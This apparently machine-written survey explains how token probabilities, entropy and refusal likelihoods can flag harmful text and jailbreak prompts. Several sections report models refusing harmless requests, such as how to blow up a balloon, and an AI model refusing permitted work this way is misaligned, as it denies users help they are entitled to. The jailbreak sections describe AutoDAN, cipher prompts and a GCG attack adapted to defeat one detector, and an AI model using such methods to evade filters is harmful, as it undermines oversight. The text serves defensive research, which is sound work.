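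A filter can still work when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose that post-training squares the odds on every question with two possible answers. Odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.84. The order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but a filter with a threshold of 0.80 now passes answers that it used to block. GPT-4o's results on medical exam questions fit this pattern. Its probabilities ranked the answers fairly well, but the threshold had to be close to 100%.

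A model update does more damage to a filter when it changes scores unevenly. Detoxification raised perplexity about twice as much for tweets mentioning minorities as for other harmless tweets. This changed the tweets' order as well as their scores, so no single new threshold can correct it. Developers therefore need to recheck a filter after each model update, and separately for different groups of users. Guard models' verdicts raise similar calibration questions.

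### How wide the gap has to be

A real and stable difference in average scores can still be too small to use. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of the same width, with a lower average for the harmful outputs. The table shows what happens when a filter has to catch 90% of harmful outputs.

| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | AUC | Harmless outputs flagged |
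|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4% |

The highest AUC in the simplification study was 0.907, which corresponds to a gap of just under two standard deviations. The translation tests by Marashian and colleagues had AUCs of about 0.60. On these assumptions, that is a gap of only 0.36 standard deviations, and catching 90% of the errors would mean flagging 82% of the correct tokens. Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, but the calculation shows why a filter can be unusable even when its AUC sounds respectable.

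### What anomaly detection shows

Anomaly detection is the task of spotting data unlike the data a model learned from. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model can assign such data a higher likelihood than data of the familiar kind, so low probability can be a misleading warning sign. They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow used an average of 3.464 bits to encode each colour value in new CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 2.389 bits for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

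The model trained on pictures of animals and trucks gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of pictures it was trained on. The same thing happened with other kinds of image model, including PixelCNN, which builds a picture one pixel at a time, much as a language model writes one token at a time. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to animals and trucks. The house numbers scored higher partly because their images vary less, which puts them in a region where the model's likelihood is high.

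Even a model with exactly the right probabilities can fail to detect anomalies, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For continuous data, such as measurements, likelihood is a density, the amount of probability per unit of space. Describing the same data on a different scale can stretch some parts of that space and squeeze others, which changes the density. For example, suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If someone records z = x² instead, the density becomes 1 / (2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9, even though neither point has become more or less unusual.

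Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable change of scale can give data points almost any ranking by density. They also showed that one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

This proof doesn't apply directly to text. Tokens are discrete, so each text has an actual probability, and relabeling the texts doesn't change it. But Le Lan and Dinh point out a similar problem. Someone has to decide which texts count as the same, and choices about tokens, word forms or language can change the result. For example, a language model treats "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" as separate events, though a reader might consider them the same.

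Another difficulty, that the most probable text may be abnormal, does carry over fully. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of -51.1. A typical sequence with 60 heads has a log-probability of -67.3. Getting 100 heads in a row would suggest a fault, but a filter that flags low probability would rate it the safest sequence. Similarly, Seo and colleagues note that perplexity filters often accept repetitive noise as valid text.

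Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that probability is also a poor guide for DNA, which, like text, consists of discrete letters. They trained a model on DNA from known bacteria and tested whether low probability could identify DNA from bacteria discovered later. The AUC was only 0.626. The probabilities depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and is little help in telling whether one is new.

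An anomaly detector can at best identify text that is unlike its training data. A language model's training data contains plenty of abuse, falsehoods and dangerous instructions, so even a perfect anomaly detector would let similar text through.

### Comparing a harmful source with a harmless one

A better test asks where a text is more likely to have come from. Let p(x) be the probability that a harmless source produces text x, and q(x) the probability that a harmful source does. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, states that the best test flags a text whenever

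q(x) / p(x) > c

for some constant c. No other test catches more harmful text without also flagging more harmless text.

The reason is similar to shopping on a budget. Flagging text x adds p(x) to the false positive rate and q(x) to the true positive rate. The best way to spend a limited allowance of false positives is to start with the texts that offer the most q for each unit of p. To prove it, let A be the set of texts that the ratio test flags, and B the set that some other test flags with no more false positives. Every text that is in A but not in B has q(x) > c × p(x), and every text that is in B but not in A has q(x) ≤ c × p(x). It follows that

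q(A) − q(B) ≥ c × (p(A) − p(B)) ≥ 0

so the ratio test catches at least as much harmful text as its rival.

Filtering on low probability uses only p. It matches the best test whenever the ratio q(x) / p(x) rises as p(x) falls. This would happen, for example, if the harmful source were equally likely to produce any text. But real harmful sources reuse certain phrases, so the ratio may be highest for texts that are not especially rare. The invented example below compares text messages from scammers with messages from everyone else.

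| Message | Probability from a harmless sender | Probability from a scammer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at six" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| "Your parcel is waiting, click here" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Each of 800 unusual messages | 0.001 | 0.000125 | 0.125 |

The unusual messages, which include names, jokes and dialect, have the lowest probabilities, so a filter based on p alone flags them first. Flagging them all blocks 80% of the harmless messages and catches only 10% of the scammers' messages. The filter's AUC is 0.21, far worse than guessing. The ratio test flags the parcel message first, and this catches 80% of the scammers' messages while blocking 5% of the harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.91.

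For a language model, the logarithm of the ratio is easy to compute. It is the text's sequence score under a model of harmful writing minus its score under a model of harmless writing. Words to which both models assign the same probability cancel out, and so does much of the effect of length. For continuous data, the ratio also removes Le Lan and Dinh's problem, because rescaling the data changes both densities by the same factor. However, as they stress, someone has to specify the second source, which means guessing in advance what the bad examples will look like.

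Ren and colleagues got around this by using a model of background patterns as their second source. They trained it on copies of the normal data in which they had randomly changed typically 10% to 20% of the pixels or letters. This destroyed most of the meaningful structure but kept crude features such as the share of black pixels. They then flagged data to which the normal model did not assign a much higher probability than the background model did.

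| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUC, likelihood alone | AUC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.091 | 0.996 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of newer bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement on images is large, but the DNA result is probably a better guide to results on text. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate for DNA fell only from 66% to 47%. The background model also represents noise rather than harm, so this version of the ratio still detects unfamiliar data, whether or not it is harmful.

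In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on web pages labelled as adult or harmful, then treated low perplexity as a sign of harm. After training on 23,702 such pages, the model separated harmful from harmless documents with an F1 score of 99% in their test. It also flagged a plausible 1% of a large sample of ordinary web text, while classifiers they had trained on tweets flagged more than 70%.

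The model did much worse on new web data. It flagged all 28 labelled documents in a file that had supplied some of its training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file not used in training. (The published table appears to swap two columns, but the discussion makes the meaning fairly clear.) The model also flagged 1,225 other documents in the new file. Jansen and colleagues suggest that these were harmful pages without labels, but they did not report checking them by hand.

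The 99% score was probably misleading for two reasons. The harmless test documents came from different sources, such as Wikipedia, subtitles and emails, so the model could do well by recognising a certain kind of web page. The harmful test documents also had very low perplexities, often below 5, which suggests that many of them nearly repeated pages from the training set. Dividing each document's probability by its probability under a model of ordinary web pages would have brought the method closer to the Neyman-Pearson test, and might have reduced the first problem.

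*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) also treats high probability as the warning sign, but measures the probability of a hateful phrase placed after a document.

Even an ideal likelihood ratio would be unreliable for much dangerous content. The same sentence about a toxic chemical may appear in a safety manual and in a poisoner's instructions. If both sources are equally likely to produce it, the ratio is 1 and the text offers no evidence about which one it came from. To tell the sources apart, a filter needs information from outside the sentence, such as what the user asked for. The method also assumes that nobody is rewording harmful text to make it look ordinary.

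## Whether a model hesitates when it writes something dangerous

The likelihood ratio needs a second model, one of harmful writing. An approach that takes less compute is to measure the chatbot's own confidence as it writes. Developers train chatbots both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, puts these two kinds of training in conflict. If the conflict carries over into the reply, the model may spread its probability over more tokens than usual, and a filter could look for that. "Hesitation" here means only this spread, which is measured by entropy. Harmful replies have higher entropy than refusals. A filter would also need them to have higher entropy than helpful replies, and there is much less evidence for that.

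Suppose someone bluntly asks for help with a burglary, and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" 0.02. The entropy at the first token is 0.10. A jailbreak might bring both probabilities to 0.5, which raises the entropy to 0.69. But the entropy is even higher for a harmless question whose answer has four equally likely openings, even though there is no conflict between refusing and complying.

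### Refusals against harmful answers

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested four chat models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. They computed the entropy at each of a response's n tokens and took the average:

H̄ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

They then compared the safe responses, which were refusals, with the harmful ones.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Effect size | Best gap between true and false positive rates |
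|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.015 | 57 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.580 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.938 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.828 | 48 points |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The last column comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and shows what a filter could achieve with the best threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, such a filter might flag 80% of the harmful responses and 23% of the refusals. The difference is real, but a filter based on it alone would make many mistakes. The threshold would also have to change from model to model. For example, 0.8 lies between the two means for Llama-3.1-8B but below both for Qwen2.5-3B.

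Shen and colleagues explain the gap by the way safety training works. A model practises refusing over and over, so its replies to dangerous requests come to follow a small set of templates:

P(reply | dangerous request) ≈ Σ αᵣ × P(reply | template r)

where αᵣ is the weight of template r. Once the first few words have settled which template the model is using, the rest is nearly certain. If a model chooses evenly between two fixed refusals of twenty tokens each, the choice adds 0.69 to the entropy once, or 0.035 per token on average. Shen and colleagues add that a jailbreak creates a conflict between these practised refusals and unfamiliar harmful text, and they conclude that models inherently "know" when to refuse.

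Refusal templates could produce the whole entropy gap between refusals and harmful answers, even if the model has no internal conflict about writing harmful text. Nearly all free prose is less predictable than a stock phrase, whether or not it is harmful. If the average entropy is 0.5 for refusals and 1.1 for both helpful and harmful answers, refusals and harmful answers differ by 0.6, but entropy does not distinguish harmful answers from helpful ones.

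The timing of the gap also fits the template explanation better. Shen and colleagues found that harmful responses have higher entropy throughout, not only at the start. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason to doubt that a conflict would last so long. They paired each of 256 dangerous requests with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability that two base models (models that have not yet been through post-training) gave to each successive token of the replies. After the first few tokens, the probabilities rose sharply for both kinds of reply and stayed high. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A safety-trained model that has started a harmful answer may therefore continue it much as a base model would, with little sign of conflict. This argument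 is indirect, because Lyu and colleagues did not measure these probabilities in safety-trained models.

Shen and colleagues also used low entropy as a training reward. Their method samples several replies to each prompt and rewards those with lower average entropy than the others. After training on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.1% of jailbreaks, up from 84.3%. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered the figure to 72.1%. The signal is therefore useful for training, but hesitation isn't needed to explain this result either, since a reward for predictable text will favour stock refusals over free prose. It may do so even when the request is harmless. Shen and colleagues saw their model occasionally refuse harmless questions late in training, and they warn that pushing entropy too low can cause this.

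### What stock phrases do to the numbers

Refusals in training data are very repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of token frequencies across each dataset, not of a model's predictions, and found about 9.18 for safety data and 12.05 for general instruction data. If the figures are in bits, as they probably are, the safety data is as varied as text that uses about 580 tokens equally often, and the general data as text that uses about 4,200. A measure of variety in two-word sequences was 0.048 for the safety data and 0.205 for the general data.

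A more direct test is to change the wording of refusals in the training data and see whether the entropy changes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only which parts of the refusal they kept. Training with the stock statements gave lower entropy at the first token than training on explanations alone, both for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that resemble them.

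Llama-3.1-8B was about equally safe after either kind of training. It complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set in both cases. In another, it complied with 2% after training on stock statements and explanations, and 6% after training on explanations alone. The stock statements therefore made the model more confident without making it much safer. They also made it worse at recognising harmless requests. The model trained on both complied with only 39% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set, compared with 71% for the model trained on explanations alone. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both apologised and refused, while the other gave instructions. An entropy filter would tend to score such a mistaken refusal favourably.

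Stock phrases can also cause a detector to miss harmful prompts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a study, carried out largely by AI agents, that tried to detect jailbreaks using semantic entropy, the measure that groups sampled answers by meaning. The researchers hoped a jailbreak would produce a mixture of refusals, compliant answers and hedges. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the method missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts. Consistent, formulaic refusals accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses.

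Many of these misses were harmless because the model had refused. They count as misses only because the study labelled the prompts rather than the replies. Shen and colleagues' test counted the same kind of refusal as safe, which made entropy look like a good signal. The agents' work also needed human correction, including for degenerate outputs, so its exact figures should be read with some caution.

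### Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured entropy while a model was reading a prompt, before it wrote anything. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities. Nikolenko and colleagues converted the model's state at eight layers into next-token probabilities, as if each were the last. Their most successful score was the share of steps from one token to the next at which the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen models and up for Gemma.

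This score separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones very well at a layer about 69% of the way through the network. It did not separate them from harmless prompts written to resemble harmful requests, such as a prompt about drug use in a story.

| Model | Mean AUC, ordinary harmless prompts | Mean AUC, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
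| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

All three figures in the last column are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful.

The Llama and Gemma models in this study were base models, so they had no safety training for a jailbreak to conflict with. Llama still reached 0.941, the same as Qwen3-8B, which had been post-trained, so hesitation caused by safety training cannot explain Llama's result. The study measured prompts rather than replies, so it doesn't refute Shen and colleagues directly. But it shows that a signal that looks excellent can do worse when tested on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

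### Confidence in the first token

If a conflict shows anywhere, it should show at the start of the reply, where the model either begins to refuse or begins to comply. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, built a detector on this idea, called Free Jailbreak Detection. They expected jailbreaks to lower first-token confidence in two ways. Some jailbreaks pit the user's instructions against safety training. Others use formats that safety training did not cover, such as ciphers. The detector works as follows:

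1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt.
2. Compute the model's raw scores for the first token of the reply.
3. Divide the scores by a temperature and convert them into probabilities.
4. Flag the prompt as a jailbreak if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The instruction is meant to raise confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction had more influence on the first token when the prompt was harmless. They suggest that jailbreaks draw most of the model's attention.

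The temperature in step 3 is used only for detection and doesn't affect the reply. It helps because it can change which of two prompts has the lower top probability and so looks more suspicious. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 after prompt A and 10, 8 and 8 after prompt B. At a temperature of 1, the highest probability is 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B, so A looks more suspicious. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 0.62 and 0.58, so B looks more suspicious. Raising the temperature lowers the top token's probability more when several other tokens have scores close to it than when only one does. Chen and colleagues report that jailbreaks tend to produce the pattern seen in B, and they chose the temperature using training data.

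The detector was tested on Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, all models from 2023. The table shows the detector's AUC against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves natural-sounding jailbreaks by repeatedly altering and recombining prompts.

| Method | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence alone | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
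| With the added instruction | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| With both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

On Vicuna, low confidence suggested that the prompt was harmless. The reversal was even stronger on the larger Vicuna-13B, where confidence with temperature scaling had an AUC of 0.047. A likely reason is that attacks of this kind search for prompts that make a chosen harmful reply as probable as possible, so a successful search could leave the model very confident about its first word.

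Whether high or low confidence is the better warning sign depends on both the model and the attack. On Vicuna-13B, treating high confidence as the warning sign would give an AUC of 0.953, slightly better than the full method's 0.937. On Vicuna-7B, confidence with temperature scaling had an AUC of 0.171 against AutoDAN and 0.797 against jailbreaks written in cipher. Nobody can know in advance which kind of attack will come, so neither direction is safe to rely on.

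Most of the detector's performance comes from the added instruction, which makes the results harder to interpret as hesitation. The score depends heavily on how strongly a prompt competes with that one fixed sentence, and a long or strangely worded prompt might compete strongly even if it were harmless. The harmless prompts in the test came from general collections of conversations, reasoning problems and comprehension questions, so they give little idea of how the detector would treat a harmless role-play or a question about poisons. The score also ignores which token is most likely, so unlike methods that track refusal tokens, it can't distinguish a confident "Sure" from a confident "Sorry".

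The detector adds almost no time, as its name suggests. Generating replies to the test prompts took 396 seconds with it and 394 seconds without it. The instruction changes the replies somewhat, though. Replies with and without the instruction scored 0.74 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

An attacker who knows about the detector can defeat it. The GCG attack uses a model's internal calculations to find a suffix that makes a harmful reply more likely, and Chen and colleagues adapted it to search with the detector in place. Against this adapted attack, the detector's AUC on Vicuna-7B was 0.476, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.796 against AutoDAN. The detector still worked against prompts that they optimised on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then tried on Vicuna-7B, with AUCs of 0.902 and 0.889.

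Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret. Four other instructions gave AUCs between 0.916 and 0.962 against AutoDAN on Llama2-7B, so an operator could also vary the instruction. But secrecy is a weak defence if attackers can keep trying, and anyone can download Vicuna and practise on it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to today's reasoning models, because their first token starts their reasoning and may reveal little about whether they will comply.

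### Confidence over the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, come closest to comparing harmful answers with helpful ones. They let a model write ten tokens, always choosing the most probable, and compute a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers had developed to detect made-up answers:

TokenSAR = Σ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

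where pᵢ is the probability of token i and wᵢ is its weight. A token gets more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence more, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose a reply has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8. TokenSAR is 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 1.20 = 0.98, compared with 0.65 for equal weights. Rubenbauer and colleagues call the score a measure of entropy, but it uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. With equal weights, it would be the logarithm of perplexity.

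The experiment used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives the average score for the middle half of the replies in each group. The last column shows how many of the plainly harmful prompts the model answered, according to a search for refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Plainly harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
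| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% |

By the same count, the five models answered between 96% and 100% of the jailbreaks. The Llama-3-8B scores of 0.15 and 0.44 therefore compare helpful answers with replies to successful jailbreaks. Stock refusals cannot explain the difference, so it is the best evidence for hesitation so far.

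However, the jailbreaks differed from the other prompts in wording as well as purpose. One has colour names and strings of digits scattered through the request, along with an instruction to answer as an evil villain. A reply in a villain's voice can open in many ways, so its first ten tokens may be hard to predict whatever follows.

Mistral's results suggest that the odd wording affects the score more than the danger does. Mistral answered most of the plainly harmful requests, and its average score for them was 0.14, hardly above the 0.12 for harmless requests. If it has too little safety training for a plain request for something dangerous to raise its score much, a conflict with that training is unlikely to explain why the score rises to 0.59 when the request is put in a jailbreak prompt. This evidence is imperfect because the search for refusal phrases works poorly on Mistral, so some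 of the responses counted as answers may have been refusals.

The DeepSeek model's results show the same pattern but are even harder to interpret. The model normally begins by writing out its reasoning, so the first ten tokens may not include any of the answer. The upper and lower quartiles of its jailbreak scores were also both 0.81, which suggests that it began many of those replies with the same words.

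TokenSAR had mixed results as a detector. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so TokenSAR flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. On Llama-3-8B, it flagged every successful jailbreak, and 72% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.84. The unweighted version scored 0.69 and a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored 0.63, although the guard model had only ten tokens of text to classify. TokenSAR failed on Vicuna, where jailbreaks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to Vicuna's weak safety training. They could not properly test a fifth family of models, Falcon3, because none of their jailbreaks worked on it. They also assumed that attackers would not optimise prompts to evade the score.

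In a larger test, they took 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and turned the harmful ones into 200 jailbreaks. The F1 score on Llama-3-8B was 0.81, almost as high as before. So TokenSAR still worked when the harmless prompts sounded sensitive, whereas Nikolenko and colleagues' signal had failed. But only the harmful requests were put inside jailbreaks, with colour names and villains. A fairer comparison would put a request for a bread recipe inside the same jailbreak. If the recipe also scored around 0.44 on Llama-3-8B, TokenSAR would be detecting strange prompts rather than dangerous replies.

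## The probability of a refusal or of a verdict

Scoring a text by how predictable it is makes it hard to distinguish strange requests from dangerous ones. Another option is to add a statement such as "this is unsafe" after the text and measure the probability of that statement. A high probability suggests that the text is harmful. Because the statement is the same for every text, a text no longer looks suspect merely for being long or oddly worded.

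In theory, this is also a way to get the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a share π of all texts comes from the harmful source. By Bayes' rule, the chance that text x is one of them is

P(harmful | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

where q and p are the text's probabilities under the harmful and harmless sources, as before. This chance rises with q(x) / p(x), so accurate verdicts would rank texts in the same order as the Neyman-Pearson test. If scammers send 10% of the messages in the earlier example, the parcel message has a 64% chance of coming from a scammer, "See you at six" has 7%, and each unusual message has 1.4%. Nobody needs to train a separate model of scammers' writing, but the verdicts do have to be accurate.

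### A hateful phrase as a probe

Ngo and colleagues used an early form of this idea in 2021 to clean training data. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, which they called trigger phrases. One claims that "social justice warriors" hate white people. They put each phrase after an excerpt from the start of a web page and measured its log-probability with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. A page's score is its highest result for any phrase:

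score(d) = max ln P(t | d), over all trigger phrases t

A racist sentence is a more natural continuation of racist propaganda than of a recipe, so a high score suggests that the page is harmful. After removing pages that contained words on a blocklist, Ngo and colleagues removed every page that scored above -4.0, which made the dataset 3.7% smaller. The cutoff is probably an average log-probability per token, since a total of -4.0 would give the whole phrase an implausibly high probability of 1.8%.

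Eleven people checked samples of the pages and found that 9.4% of the high-scoring pages, roughly the top tenth, were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. If the high-scoring group was exactly the top tenth, the method caught about 61% of the harmful pages and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable for training data, where losing a harmless page matters little, but it would be far too high for a chatbot. Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text, as measured by an automatic toxicity scorer.

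Another 5.9% of the high-scoring pages explained or criticised hateful views. This weakness is predictable, because an essay against racism also makes a racist sentence more likely to follow, for instance as a quotation. The method found more harmful text with phrases about politics than with phrases about sexism or homophobia, and it did not work reliably with models of 355 million parameters or fewer.

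### The chance of a refusal

Chatbots with safety training tend to refuse dangerous requests, so their probability of refusing can help flag them. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) estimated this probability for Llama 2 by sampling 100 replies to each prompt and counting those that began with a refusal phrase. With the best threshold, this method correctly classified about 80% of a set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts.

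However, estimating refusal probability from 100 replies per prompt caught no toxic prompts when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. Llama 2 seems to have refused some harmless prompts all 100 times. No toxic prompt can score higher than that, so no threshold could separate toxic prompts from these harmless ones. Many more samples might distinguish a refusal probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, but even 100 replies per prompt are too many for practical use.

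A cheaper approximation adds up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal:

R(x) = P("Sorry" | x) + P("Cannot" | x) + P("I" | x) + …

This takes no sampling, but it is only approximate because "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help". Hu and colleagues therefore built a detector called MULI, which uses every token in the vocabulary and learns how much each one matters:

score(x) = b + Σ wᵢ zᵢ(x)

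Here zᵢ is the log-odds that token i comes first, ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), rescaled to a standard mean and spread. Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones. A penalty on large weights pushes most weights close to zero, which makes this a sparse logistic regression.

The table shows the share of toxic prompts caught on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

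| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MULI on Llama 2 | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Raw score of "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 49.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39.0% | 6.1% |

The comparison favours MULI because it was trained on other prompts from ToxicChat. On an OpenAI dataset it had not trained on, MULI caught about 25% at the stricter limit, compared with about 15% for each of its two rivals. The figures at 0.1% are also uncertain because ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so that limit allows only four false alarms.

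Much of the information about whether a prompt is toxic is in tokens the model would almost never write. When Hu and colleagues used plain probabilities instead of log-odds, the share of toxic prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 81.2% to 1.1%. If a toxic prompt raises the probability of "Cannot" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log-probability rises by 6.9 but the probability by only 0.001. An interface that returns only the twenty most likely tokens would leave out most of this information.

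Hu and colleagues suggest that MULI detects a model's tendency to refuse, even when the model goes on to comply. In support, they found that models that resisted jailbreaks better generally made better detectors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2, an early model not trained to refuse, still caught 40.9% of toxic prompts at 1% false positives. In the final Llama 2 detector, "Cannot" and "Unable" had some of the largest weights, but the weight of "Sorry" was close to zero. The regression therefore probably also learns which subjects tend to be toxic. Its worst false alarms include "Tell me something risque", and it missed a request for "Walter whites recipe", an allusion to a fictional drug maker.

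### Training a token to stand for refusal

A developer can also make the refusal probability easier to measure. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put one special token before every refusal in the training data and another before every ordinary reply. When the model is in use, the program makes it refuse if the refusal token's probability exceeds a threshold T. One token now covers every wording of a refusal, and the operator can change how often the model refuses by adjusting T, without retraining it.

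Llama 3 8B was trained on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals, then tested on 1,000 questions it should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer. Lowering T, the probability threshold for refusing, produced more correct refusals and more mistaken ones. The refusal token improved this trade-off when the training data also included about 1,000 acceptable requests that resembled unacceptable ones.

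A high refusal probability in this system doesn't necessarily mean that a request is dangerous, because safety is only one of the five kinds of refusal in the data. Others include refusals of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The refusal token can also help prevent factual errors. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells, the model pointed out the mistake with a low threshold but answered 1952 with a high one. Jain and colleagues also trained a separate token for each kind of refusal, which lets an operator be strict about dangerous requests and lenient about vague ones.

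### Asking whether an answer is true

For harmful errors, it is natural to test the statement that the answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True".

This avoids the competition between wordings. All twenty wordings of the safety warning in the earlier example could get a P(True) of 0.9, even though the model assigned each one a low probability.

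Kadavath and colleagues tested the method on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and the last words of stories. Keeping only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised the accuracy of their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The main weakness was that models tended to give their own answers too high a P(True). Showing the model several of its other sampled answers before asking about a given answer helped. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, though they mostly improved calibration rather than the ranking of right and wrong answers.

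They also examined how post-training affected the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities looked badly calibrated afterwards, but adjusting the temperature largely corrected them on several tests. This suggests that post-training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without changing their order.

P(True) can't flag a myth that the model has learned as fact. It is also unsuited to detecting dangerous content, because correct instructions for making a poison should get a high P(True).

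### Judging a request by how a reply might begin

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, test a prompt by attaching possible openings of a reply to it. Some openings agree to help, such as "Of course, let's work through this step by step." Others refuse. The score is

s(x) = average log-probability of the refusals − average log-probability of the agreements

with both averages taken per token. If the refusals average -0.8 and the agreements -2.0, the score is 1.2, and a filter blocks the prompt if that exceeds its threshold. The model never has to write these openings, so the method can compare whole phrases rather than first tokens alone.

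Hand-written openings worked well on some models and badly on others, so Yang and colleagues searched for better ones. They built openings token by token, keeping those whose average log-probability differed most between 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUC across five datasets.

| Model | Hand-written openings | Searched openings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.299 | 0.840 |
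| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.685 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.912 | 0.915 |

On Qwen3-8B, the hand-written refusal openings tended to be less likely after harmful prompts than after harmless ones. Qwen3 models can reason before they answer, so a polite refusal may be unnatural immediately after the prompt. The search also found openings that are closer to verdicts on the request than to refusals, including "This is extremely dangerous" for Llama-3.1-70B and "Harming" and "Hateful" for Qwen3-8B.

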